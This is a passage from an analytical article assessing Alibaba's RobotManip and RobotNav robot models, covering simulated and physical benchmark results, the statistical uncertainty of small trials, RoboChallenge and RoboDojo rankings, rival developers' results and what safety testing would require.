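|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-R1-10B | 0.72 | 4% | 16% |
| Alpamayo-R1-0.5B | 0.35 | 9% | 19% |
| RobotNav 8B | 0.17 | 22% | 27% |
| RobotNav 4B | 0.15 | 22% | 34% |

The Alpamayo models are driving specialists suited to this test, so they were likely to beat RobotNav. But the smaller one scores twice as high as RobotNav 8B with a sixteenth as many parameters. Like StarVLA's drop on RoboTwin, the contrast with NAVSIM shows that a model can do very well on familiar scenes and badly when conditions change. RobotNav's car leaves the road in more than a quarter of scenarios, which is far from safe.

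### Answering questions with a planner

In embodied question answering, a robot explores a building to answer something like "Is there a mug in the sink?" RobotNav does this together with its planner, so the scores belong to the whole system:

| Benchmark | Best earlier system, FAST-EQA | RobotNav with Qwen3.5-Plus | RobotNav with Qwen3.6-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| HM-EQA | 69.2% | 74.1% | 76.7% |
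| MT-EQA | 50.5% | 52.1% | 54.4% |
| EXPRESS-Bench, out of 100 | 68.7 | 77.7 | 79.3 |

In the report's abstract, the team gives the improvements on HM-EQA and EXPRESS-Bench as 10.8% and 15.4%. These are relative figures, equivalent to 7.5 and 10.6 percentage points. The claim of 77% fewer navigation steps depends on the choice of rival. On HM-EQA's step measure, the team's system scored 0.15 and FAST-EQA scored 0.65. The reduction is 25% when compared with Graph-EQA, which had the lowest score among the rivals, 0.20, but answered only 63.5% of the questions correctly.

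Part of the lead comes from the planner. The upgrade to Qwen3.6-Plus accounts for 2.6 of the 7.5 points on HM-EQA and 2.3 of the 3.9 on MT-EQA. The rest could come from RobotNav's driving, from the evidence notebook, or from Qwen3.5-Plus being better at reading pictures than the models in earlier systems. The route-following, search and tracking scores are better evidence about RobotNav itself, because those tests didn't use a planner.

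## Trials on physical robots

RobotManip's largest leads over π0.5 come from Alibaba's own physical trials. It beat π0.5 by 46 percentage points on familiar tasks and by 50 on tasks with new objects, clutter or lighting. In the simulated tests, its biggest overall lead was 23 points. Physical trials are slow because someone has to put the objects back after every attempt, and these two comparisons had a combined total of only 75 attempts per model.

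### An ALOHA robot with 22.9 hours of demonstrations

The team used the CobotMagic, a two-armed ALOHA robot made by AgileX, and fine-tuned RobotManip on 22.9 hours of remote-controlled demonstrations. It then gave RobotManip, π0.5 and StarVLA five attempts at each of seven familiar tasks. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* lists these successes:

| Familiar task | StarVLA | π0.5 | RobotManip |
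|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the table | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Stack three bowls | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Put a toy melon in a bowl | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Fold a towel | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Put a block in a drawer and close it | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Insert a disc in a slot | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Stack three blocks | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Total out of 35 | 7 (20%) | 15 (43%) | 31 (89%) |

RobotManip and π0.5 did almost equally well at clearing the table, stacking bowls and folding a towel, with 14 and 13 successes out of 15. Most of the gap between them comes from the drawer, disc and block tasks, where π0.5 failed every time. These tasks need more precision or more steps. To put the block away, for example, the robot has to grip a small handle, pull the drawer open, drop the block in and push the drawer shut. The disc task was the hardest for RobotManip, because one arm has to pass the disc to the other, which then lines it up with a matching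 slot.

In four more tasks, the team changed the surroundings, the objects or the way the instruction identified them. Each model had ten attempts at each:

| Task under new conditions | What was new | StarVLA | π0.5 | RobotManip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the named objects in a basket | Clutter, objects | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Stack the left or right bowl on the other | Clutter, objects, "left" and "right" | 0 | 1 | 10 |
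| Put a knife or spoon on a towel | Clutter, small objects, distractors | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Put a banana on a towel | Flashing disco light | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Total out of 40 | | 0 (0%) | 15 (38%) | 35 (88%) |

RobotManip's success rate is almost the same as on the familiar tasks, but the tasks are different too, so the comparison can't show whether the new conditions had an effect. Three of the four new tasks also change several conditions at once. The fourth, the banana task, changes only the lighting, but the team gives no result for it under normal light.

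In describing these trials, the team says RobotManip trained on the 22.9 hours of demonstrations but doesn't say whether π0.5 and StarVLA did. The comparison is fair only if all three models trained on them.

### What five attempts can show

A model that succeeds five times out of five could still fail fairly often. One way to estimate how often is the 95% Wilson interval, a range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For a success rate p in n attempts, its two ends are

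(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. When every attempt succeeds, the lower end simplifies to n/(n + z²). Five out of five gives 5/8.84, or about 57%.

| Result | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 57% to 100% |
| 0 of 5 | 0% | 0% to 43% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 72% to 100% |
| RobotManip, familiar tasks (31 of 35) | 89% | 74% to 95% |
| π0.5, familiar tasks (15 of 35) | 43% | 28% to 59% |
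| RobotManip, new conditions (35 of 40) | 88% | 74% to 95% |
| π0.5, new conditions (15 of 40) | 38% | 24% to 53% |

The results for single tasks are therefore very rough, but RobotManip's overall lead is too large to be due to chance. The intervals treat every attempt as independent, which probably makes them too narrow. Attempts at the same task share a robot, a room and often a set of objects, so a badly placed camera could spoil all five.

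The intervals also don't cover bias in how people run the trials. Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025) report in *RoboChallenge*, their paper on the benchmark of that name, that the measured success rate can vary from 0% to 100% even with the same model, task and objects. They compared three kinds of tester on two tasks. People who had recorded the training demonstrations tried to arrange the objects as they had before. Newcomers had only the written instructions, and their results were less stable. The models' developers got the best results, because they noticed where the robot tended to succeed and kept putting the objects there.

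Choosing at random which model runs next and not telling the tester which one it is would reduce this problem, but Alibaba's description of its trials mentions neither precaution. The gap between 31 and 15 successes is probably too large for object placement alone to explain, but helpful placement could have added several points to it.

### A smaller lead with 130 demonstrations

On a two-armed ARX robot, the team fine-tuned all three models on the same 130 demonstrations, 50 for unscrewing a bottle cap and 20 for each of four other tasks. Each model again had ten attempts per task. The team's averages for these trials give credit for individual steps:

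| Task | π0.5, steps | RobotManip, steps | π0.5, whole task | RobotManip, whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put away three fruits | 53.3% | 56.7% | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Put two blocks in a drawer | 25.0% | 37.5% | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Fold a towel twice | 20.0% | 30.0% | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Insert a screw | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Unscrew a cap | 40.0% | 53.3% | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
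| All five | 29.7% | 37.5% | 6 of 50 | 12 of 50 |

The step averages overstate how often both models finished the whole task. In ten trials with the fruit, RobotManip placed the first piece nine times, the second five times and the third three times. It completed 17 of 30 steps, or 56.7%, but put away all the fruit in only three trials.

RobotManip completed the whole task in 24% of attempts and π0.5 in 12%. The 95% intervals are 14% to 37% and 6% to 24%, so this difference could be due to chance. StarVLA didn't complete any of the tasks. No model inserted the screw, although RobotManip and π0.5 each passed it from one arm to the other twice.

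All three models controlled the end effector rather than the joints. That may have favored RobotManip, because π0.5 did better with joint control in Alibaba's simulated test of new robots.

The lower scores on ARX suggest that a customer with 20 demonstrations of a task might get a robot that often starts well but usually doesn't finish. The tasks and the robot changed along with the amount of fine-tuning data, so the scores don't show how much RobotManip depends on that amount. RobotManip did better on other ARX tasks in the transfer trial described earlier, when the team added demonstrations from an ALOHA robot.

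### How RoboChallenge works

RoboChallenge lets developers test their models on robots they don't own. The robotics company Dexmal created it with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and it began with ten robots of four types. An entrant downloads up to 1,000 demonstrations per task and fine-tunes a model on them. During the test, the model runs on the entrant's computers, receives camera images over the internet and sends back movement commands.

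Alibaba entered Table30 v1, a benchmark of 30 tasks on or around a table, from stacking bowls to plugging in a network cable. On the specialist track, entrants can train a separate model for each task. The generalist track allows only one model for each type of robot, and that model has to handle all of the robot's tasks. Because there are four types of robot, a generalist entry can still consist of four separately fine-tuned versions of the same model.

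Each entry gets ten attempts per task, or 300 in all. The success rate is the share of attempts in which the robot completes every stage the organisers consider critical. A separate progress score gives up to ten points per attempt for the stages completed and deducts half a point for each retry. In the organisers' example of opening a drawer, reaching the drawer earns two points, turning the gripper towards the handle three, pulling the drawer open four and moving the arm back one. The last stage isn't critical, so an attempt can succeed without it.

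The organisers set aside some of the demonstrations and use their first images as guides for placing the objects. The tester sees one of these images laid over the live camera picture and moves the objects until the two match. Every model therefore starts with the objects in nearly the same positions, and the tester is less able to favour one model.

This also makes Table30 much closer to an in-distribution test than the simulated tests Alibaba prefers. Entrants train on the tasks they are tested on, and the starting positions come from the same collection of demonstrations as the training data. Yakefu and colleagues acknowledge that models could overfit to the fixed positions, though they hadn't seen this happen.

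### Alibaba's anonymous entry

Alibaba entered RobotManip on the generalist track under the name "Lira_generalist". It came first with a success rate of 45%, ahead of DM0 at 37%, and its progress score was 59.8 against 48.4. Dexmal helped develop DM0, so any bias on the organiser's part would more likely have worked against Alibaba. The lead comes almost entirely from one robot:

| Robot | Tasks | RobotManip | DM0 |
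|---|---|---|---|
| ALOHA | 11 | 46 of 110 (42%) | 21 of 110 (19%) |
| ARX5 | 11 | 51 of 110 (46%) | 50 of 110 (45%) |
| UR5 | 6 | 31 of 60 (52%) | 35 of 60 (58%) |
| Franka | 2 | 7 of 20 (35%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Total | 30 | 135 of 300 (45%) | 111 of 300 (37%) |

On the three other robots together, DM0 had 90 successes and RobotManip 89. RobotManip's strength on the ALOHA robot fits the results of Alibaba's own trials. For instance, RobotManip put a pen in a pencil case nine times out of ten, compared with twice for DM0. It was also the only generalist model in Alibaba's table to pour fries onto a plate, succeeding in three attempts out of ten. A version of π0 trained for this task alone managed four out of ten.

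RobotManip did better than DM0 on 16 of the 30 tasks, worse on seven, and the same on seven. The differences were large in both directions. If the 30 tasks are treated as a sample of all the tabletop tasks people might give a robot, the 95% interval for RobotManip's average lead runs from about −4 to +20 points. RobotManip had the higher average in this trial, but DM0 could have come out ahead on a different set of 30 tasks.

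#### Where RobotManip failed

RobotManip scored 0% on eight of the 30 tasks. The most surprising failure was opening a drawer with the ARX5 arm, which DM0 did in nine of ten attempts. RobotManip's average of 4.7 points out of ten suggests that it usually reached the drawer and turned its gripper towards the handle, which together earn five points, but couldn't pull the drawer open. With the ALOHA robot, it also failed every attempt to put a can opener in a drawer, and scored no points. Yet in Alibaba's own trials on that type of robot, it put a block in a drawer in all five attempts, so its skill with drawers evidently doesn't carry over reliably between setups.

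On the UR5 arm, RobotManip was better than DM0 at setting plates in a rack and slightly better at sorting fruit. It was worse at hanging up a toothbrush cup and stacking two blocks. It never got paper into a shredder, while DM0 did so three times.

None of the five generalist models in Alibaba's table could press three coloured buttons in order. A picture of the buttons may not show which ones the robot has already pressed. Yakefu and colleagues found an average success rate of only 5% on tasks in which the same image can occur at different stages, which they attribute to models receiving only the current image. RobotManip-Context, the version that uses execution history, might do better on such tasks, but Alibaba reports no RoboChallenge result under that name.

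The team describes RobotManip's results on six difficult tasks as a breakthrough, with an average success rate of 36.7% against 5% for earlier generalist models. But the team highlights tasks on which RobotManip did well. The drawer and shredder tasks were also hard for most of the generalist models, and including them would lower RobotManip's average to 27.5% and raise DM0's from 5% to 18.8%.

#### How far to trust the ranking

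The comparison with π0.5 is less informative than the one with DM0. π0.5 scores 17.7% in the generalist ranking, but college volunteers fine-tuned that entry, and Yakefu and colleagues describe generalist training with only about 50 demonstrations per task. When the organisers trained π0.5 separately for each task with all the data, it scored about 43%. RobotManip roughly matches that score with far fewer models, which is impressive, but its 27-point lead on the generalist track is probably due in part to how the π0.5 entry was trained.

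Because entrants run their own models, the organisers can't check what is controlling the robot. Yakefu and colleagues say that someone could secretly use a separate model for each task, or have a person help. They rely on entrants' honesty and encourage them to publish their models so that others can reproduce the results. There is no sign that Alibaba cheated, but it hasn't released the weights that would let others check.

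The anonymous name may have kept testers from knowing that the entry was Alibaba's, but that alone doesn't make a comparison blind. Yakefu and colleagues propose a blind method in which software picks a model at random after the tester has arranged the objects, but they weren't yet using it in October 2025. RoboArena, another ranking based on physical robots, bases its scores on many people's choices between two models whose identities they don't know, according to *MESA* (2026), a paper on a simulated benchmark.

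Alibaba's first place dates from June 2026. The contest accepts new entries, so the 45% is a more lasting result than the rank.

### Trying again after a failed grasp

In one RoboChallenge attempt at sorting electronic products, RobotManip dropped an object twice, then put it in the right basket on the third try. The team says the model also retried in pouring, folding, wiping and sweeping tasks, and calls this behavior "emergent" because they didn't train the model specifically to retry.

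A model can retry a failed grasp without a special recovery skill, because it plans each chunk of actions from new images. In the team's own example, DM0 also tried three times but never got a secure grip, so RobotManip's advantage there came as much from a better grasp as from retrying.

The team says retrying is hard to capture in a single number and gives no figures for it. RoboChallenge's scoring partly measures it by deducting points for retries. RobotManip set the plates in the rack in all ten attempts but earned 87.5 of the 100 points. If retries caused the whole deduction, there were 25 of them, an average of 2.5 per attempt. Testers could also measure how much retrying helps by recording how often a first grasp fails and how often the robot still completes the task.

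Retries also take time and can do damage. Dropping a plastic toy twice is harmless, but a mug might not survive the first drop.

### RobotNav on a robot dog

The physical evidence for RobotNav consists of timings and demonstrations. The team tested the 4B version on the Unitree Go2, a dog-sized four-legged robot. When the model ran on a remote server, it took an average of 196 milliseconds to get from picture to plan, including transmission. When it ran on board, on an Nvidia Jetson Thor computer, the average was 204 milliseconds. For the onboard setup, the team stored the model's numbers in a more compact 8-bit format, but doesn't report whether this affected the success rate.

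Either way, the robot gets about five new plans a second and can keep walking while the model computes the next one. At 1 m/s, it moves about 20 cm per plan. If someone steps in front of it just after it takes a picture, the model has to finish the plan based on that picture before computing a new one, so the robot travels about 40 cm before it can respond. That is manageable at walking pace if the robot keeps some distance from people. A car at 50 km/h would travel more than 5 m in the same time.

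The remote server is only 8 milliseconds faster on average, but its delays vary more and occasionally spike when the network is slow. The team therefore considers the on-board computer more reliable for tasks such as following a person. The on-board computer also keeps working if the connection drops.

The *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* describes three sets of demonstrations in real buildings:

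- **An exhibition hall.** The robot dog followed written directions for 21.78 m, from a mock living room to a medical room. It was then told to walk backwards, and it retraced the route to roughly where it had started.
- **An apartment.** In four examples, a robot moved between rooms according to detailed instructions, such as stopping at the nightstand on the left side of the bed or turning round before going into the living room.
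- **A search for an umbrella.** A planner and RobotNav handled the request from Alibaba's press release, to check whether a green umbrella was still at Cotti Coffee. The robot followed a corridor, used an Alibaba logo as a landmark, found the café and reported that the umbrella appeared to be there.

The team describes the four successful apartment runs it selected as "representative" and concludes from them that RobotNav offers "reliable and precise" control. Four selected successes can't establish reliability, and the team doesn't say how many attempts it made, how often the robot failed or how another model would have done on the same routes.

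The demonstrations show that RobotNav can work outside a simulator, with real cameras and a walking robot, which isn't guaranteed for a model trained largely on simulated routes. The walk back is notable because most of the training routes go forwards. However, returning to the start of one route isn't enough to confirm the team's suggestion that the robot can find its way back to any place it has visited.

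The umbrella search is the closest of the three to a useful errand, and it would be easy to turn into a proper test. The team could repeat it 20 times, removing the umbrella or replacing it with a blue one in half of the runs. A system that always answered yes would pass Alibaba's demonstration but be wrong in those 10 runs.

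## Evidence from outside Alibaba

As of early December 2026, no outside laboratory appears to have published its own test of RobotManip. Without the weights, a laboratory would need Alibaba's help to run such a test. In RoboChallenge, others supplied the robots, but Alibaba trained and ran the model. The remaining evidence is indirect and comes mostly from rival developers and from benchmarks that test the models Alibaba uses as baselines.

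### A score that Xiaomi copied

The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi released a robot model of its own a month after RobotManip. Its report, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), lists RobotManip among the rivals on RoboCasa365, the simulated kitchen test:

| Model | Basic skills | Longer tasks from training | New longer tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 39.6% | 7.1% | 1.2% | 16.9% |
| RobotManip | 68.6% | 20.1% | 14.9% | 35.9% |
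| RLDX-1 | 67.6% | 27.9% | 8.5% | 36.0% |
| ABot-M0.6 | 79.4% | 48.3% | 7.9% | 46.6% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 80.2% | 57.1% | 32.1% | 57.4% |

Xiaomi's four figures for RobotManip all match Alibaba's to the decimal place. A new run would almost certainly have produced at least one different figure, so Xiaomi must have copied Alibaba's, and its figures don't count as a replication.

The table reverses one of Alibaba's comparisons. Alibaba reported a score of 33.2% for RLDX-1, 2.7 points below RobotManip's. Xiaomi reports 36.0% for RLDX-1, which puts it 0.1 points above RobotManip. Different test setups might explain the discrepancy. *Auriga Technical Report* (2026), which describes software for controlling robots with general AI models, distinguishes between RoboCasa365's "pretraining" and "target" kitchens. A model's score may depend on which set its developers use.

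In Xiaomi's comparison, its model succeeded at new longer tasks more than twice as often as RobotManip, which had the next-best score.

Xiaomi also reported its own score, but outsiders have tested this model elsewhere. In *A Glimpse of Training VLMs as Foundation Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran it on RoboTwin's varied scenes without first fine-tuning it on RoboTwin. It succeeded in 2.0% of 500 attempts, and π0.5 in 1.4%. Their own model, nanoAstra, succeeded in 17.8%, also without RoboTwin training.

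Xiaomi's 57.4% and 2.0% are consistent, because Xiaomi had trained the model on RoboCasa365's demonstrations before the first test. The two results show that a model's score after fine-tuning is a poor guide to how well it works without fine-tuning. Alibaba also fine-tuned RobotManip for each benchmark, so its success rate without fine-tuning is unknown.

### Many developers beat π0.5 in their own trials

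RobotManip's lead over π0.5 in Alibaba's physical trials looks less exceptional beside other developers' results. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Many Embodiments*, and Jiang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *AR-WAM*, each compared a new model with π0.5 on physical robots, as Xiaomi did:

| Who ran the trials | Tasks | Their own model | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, familiar tasks | 7 | 89% | 43% |
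| Xiaomi, with under 10 hours of data per task on average | 4 | 75% | 40% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 3 | 72% | 35% |
| Xu and colleagues | 3 | 75% | 57% |

The table can't be used to rank the four new models because the tasks and robots differ. In each comparison, the new model's developers also set up π0.5. They knew their own model better and had more reason to get the best results from it.

π0.5 does better when nobody involved has a model in the race. *RoboDojo* (2026) describes a benchmark that academic institutions run without company participation. The organisers trained the models themselves and gave each one 180 attempts on three types of two-armed robot. Three evaluators then scored every attempt under a double-blind protocol. In July 2026, π0.5 came first of ten models, with a success rate of 12.8%. People operating the same robots by remote control succeeded every time.

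The results also give reason for caution about RoboChallenge scores. DM0 came second there with 37%, well ahead of the generalist version of π0.5, but it failed all 180 attempts on RoboDojo's physical robots. The tasks were different, and the failures may be due to a mistake in setting up the model. However, different people also did the fine-tuning, and their skill may matter as much as the choice of model. Since Alibaba prepared RobotManip's RoboChallenge entry, it's unclear how much of its 45% score another team could reproduce.

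#### RoboDojo's simulated tests

RoboDojo's organisers also tested 30 models on its 42 simulated tasks. Tencent's Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA scored highest, at 8.8%, and π0.5 scored 6.9%. Expert human operators scored 76.0% using virtual-reality controls, so the tasks were hard but feasible.

These tests support Alibaba's argument that high scores on popular benchmarks can mislead. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), from the robotics team at the Chinese delivery company Meituan, describes a model built on Qwen3.5-4B, the same VLM that RobotManip uses. The model scores 93.6% on RoboTwin, about the same as RobotManip, but only 15.7% on RoboDojo, even with added information about earlier movements.

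RoboDojo would also be a good test of RobotManip's robustness to new scenes, its main advantage in Alibaba's simulated tests. When the organisers changed the objects, clutter, lighting and background, π0.5's score, which includes partial credit, fell from 20.9 to 5.8, and Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA's fell from 22.0 to 1.6. If RobotManip kept most of its score under the same changes, that would be much stronger evidence of robustness than another win on a test Alibaba ran.

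RobotManip was in neither of the July rankings. Alibaba could connect it to RoboDojo over the internet without sharing the weights, but the organisers count a result as verified only if the developer publishes the model and code.

The July scores are already out of date. By November, the best entry in Meituan's selection from the simulated ranking, WALL-OSS-1.0-lite, had reached 35.0%.

### Other teams' results with similar methods

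Research outside Alibaba can still test the ideas behind RobotManip. Xu and colleagues also measure movement along the camera's axes and train on a mix of robot data and human video. But they leave the human hands in the video and use a separate network to turn the predicted movement into commands for a particular robot.

Xu and colleagues' model transfers only some skills to a new robot, about as well as RobotManip does. On RoboTwin's easy setting, it scored 88.7% with the usual ALOHA arms and 35.0% when they swapped in ARX arms without further training. RobotManip scored 42.9% after a similar swap, but in a different test with varied scenes.

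Xu and colleagues' results also show that camera-frame movements don't make a model robust to a moved camera. Moving the camera hurt their model more than any other change in LIBERO-Plus, reducing its score to 51.2%. RobotManip-Context scored 89.9% under the same kind of change, so something other than camera-frame movements must be helping it, perhaps the converted human video.

#### Pretraining on physical robots

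Alibaba measured the benefit of RobotManip's robot pretraining only in simulation, but Xiaomi did a similar experiment with physical robots. It trained versions of its model with different amounts of robot pretraining, followed by the same further training, and tested them on four tasks in unfamiliar rooms with unfamiliar objects. The version with no robot pretraining succeeded 26% of the time. Success rose to 53% with about 2,500 hours of pretraining and to 75% with 20,000 hours. Doubling the pretraining from 10,000 to 20,000 hours added six percentage points.

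This is good evidence for large-scale pretraining in general. It supports Alibaba's training method less strongly, because Xiaomi recorded people using hand-held grippers. Those recordings show a real gripper holding a real object, which Alibaba's converted video doesn't.

At least one other developer seems to consider converted video worth using. *Meituan-Robotics-0* lists about 5,600 hours of "Ego2Robot" data, the name of the Alibaba team's follow-up conversion method, among the 23,000 hours used for InternW0-Δ. That model scores 23.9% on RoboDojo, but the score doesn't show how much the Ego2Robot data helped.

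#### Robots that ignore the instruction

*ManipScope*, whose authors include researchers at Sharpa Robotics, found that the problem RoboTwin-IF tests for is common. The researchers gave models trained on RoboTwin the same starting scene several times, naming a different object each time. A model passed only if it moved the right object first every time. Ten models passed in 39 of 1,000 scenes, or 3.9%, while picking objects at random would have passed 16%.

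The models did worse than chance because, in 68% of scenes, they moved the same object whatever the instruction was. In three training tasks that the researchers examined, that object was the one handled first in the demonstrations. π0.5 passed in 8% of scenes. An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6 passed in 44 of 50, so the instructions were clear enough to follow.

*ManipScope* didn't test RobotManip. RobotManip's lead over π0.5 on RoboTwin-IF suggests that it would do better than most models, but the *ManipScope* version is stricter because a model can't pass on a single instruction that happens to name the object it usually picks.

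### General models as rivals and partners

General-purpose models now compete with specialised ones at manipulation itself. *ManipScope* also compared them on 48 simulated tasks, with five attempts at each:

| System | Success rate | Average time per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.4% | 12 minutes |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 75.7% | 5 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62.8% | 14 minutes |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 29.5% | 47 minutes |
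| G0.5, the best specialised model | 42.3% | Not given |

The general models worked through software tools that gave them feedback, while the specialised ones controlled the robot directly, so the comparison is between complete systems rather than models alone. Even so, a developer who needs a robot to follow unusual requests and can wait several minutes may no longer need a model like RobotManip.

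Guo and colleagues measured how much computing each model needs to produce a stretch of movement. On one graphics card, π0.5 took 0.1 seconds to produce 2.7 seconds of movement. Qwen3.5-9B, a general model, needed 61 seconds of reasoning to produce 1.4 seconds of movement, which is too slow for most robots.

Language models are getting closer to the speed that robot control requires. Guo and colleagues built nanoAstra by training Qwen3.5-9B to write short commands such as "move x +5.0". On a data-centre chip, it takes 1.7 seconds to write the commands for 2.7 seconds of movement. Writing the next commands while the robot carries out the current ones reduced the robot's idle time from 35% to 7%. This is fast enough for steady work but too slow to react to sudden events, such as a mug slipping.

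Combining a general model with a specialised one may work better than using either alone. In *ManipScope*, a specialised model called DM0.5 never passed the instruction test in three scenes with ten starting positions each. When a general model chose the object and DM0.5 only carried out the movement, the pair passed from seven, six and three of the ten positions in the respective scenes.

Jiang and colleagues designed their model for this arrangement. A general model draws a box around the target and names a skill such as "pick", and a small, half-billion-parameter model produces the movement. When they replaced the box with a written instruction, success fell from 87.2% to 74.2%. The general model also keeps track of what the robot has already done. On a simulated button-pressing task that requires memory, the best version succeeded in 90% of attempts and π0.5 in none. RobotManip and the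 other generalist models failed at a similar button task in RoboChallenge.

Alibaba already pairs its robot models with a general planner, and these results suggest that the basic arrangement is sound. They also suggest that there might be fewer errors if the planner could point to the mug. It currently describes the mug in words, and RobotManip then has to find it again in the pictures.

### From pilots to regular use

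Alibaba's pilots with cloud customers show that some companies are willing to try its models. To show that the models are useful, Alibaba or a customer would need to publish how many hours the robots worked, how often a person had to step in and how the results compared with the previous way of doing the job.

*Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) assessed 324 robot models against 149 criteria drawn from industrial needs. An AI system made the individual judgements, and experts checked its reliability. Even the best models met only a fraction of the criteria, and most were strong in just a few areas. Kube and Hadwiger work at Siemens, which sells factory automation, so they know these requirements well but also have a commercial interest.

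The survey dates from March 2026, before Alibaba released Qwen-Robot. Kube and colleagues conclude that progress towards factory use depends less on benchmark scores than on factors such as safety, response time and how much work it takes to fit a model into an existing system. RobotManip, for example, needs calibrated cameras.

### What a safety test would need to measure

A robot can cause harm by obeying a dangerous request, such as putting a metal spoon in a microwave. Researchers can test for this by showing a model a scene, giving it an instruction and checking whether it recognises the danger. A robot can also hurt someone during an otherwise safe task. Testing for that requires measuring how hard it pushes on contact, how close it comes to people and how quickly it stops.

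RobotManip has no easy way to refuse a request. A chatbot can refuse in words, but RobotManip produces only movements when it controls an arm, so it would have to learn to refuse by staying still. Ordinary fine-tuning could erase that behavior, because it trains the model only on movement and the demonstrations normally show the robot doing what someone asked.

A planner could screen requests before they reach RobotManip, but it wouldn't catch dangers that arise later, such as someone reaching into the sink after the robot has been told to put a mug there. RobotManip's action template also specifies positions and gripper width but has no field for force, so the robot's own control system has to limit how hard the arm pushes. That limit would apply whichever model was controlling the robot.

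For RobotNav, Alibaba does report collision rates from the simulated person-following test. But brushing against a chair and knocking someone over both count as collisions, so a customer who wants robots near people would also need physical tests.

Releasing the weights would let outsiders run such tests, but it would also let them retrain the model to remove any caution it had learned. Alibaba couldn't recall the copies or block a user, whereas it can cut off a customer who misuses a model running on its own servers. That control does little to prevent the misuse of robot models in general, since anyone can already download π0.5. As a compromise, outsiders could use RoboDojo's remote connection to measure how RobotManip behaves around people and obstacles while Alibaba kept the weights.
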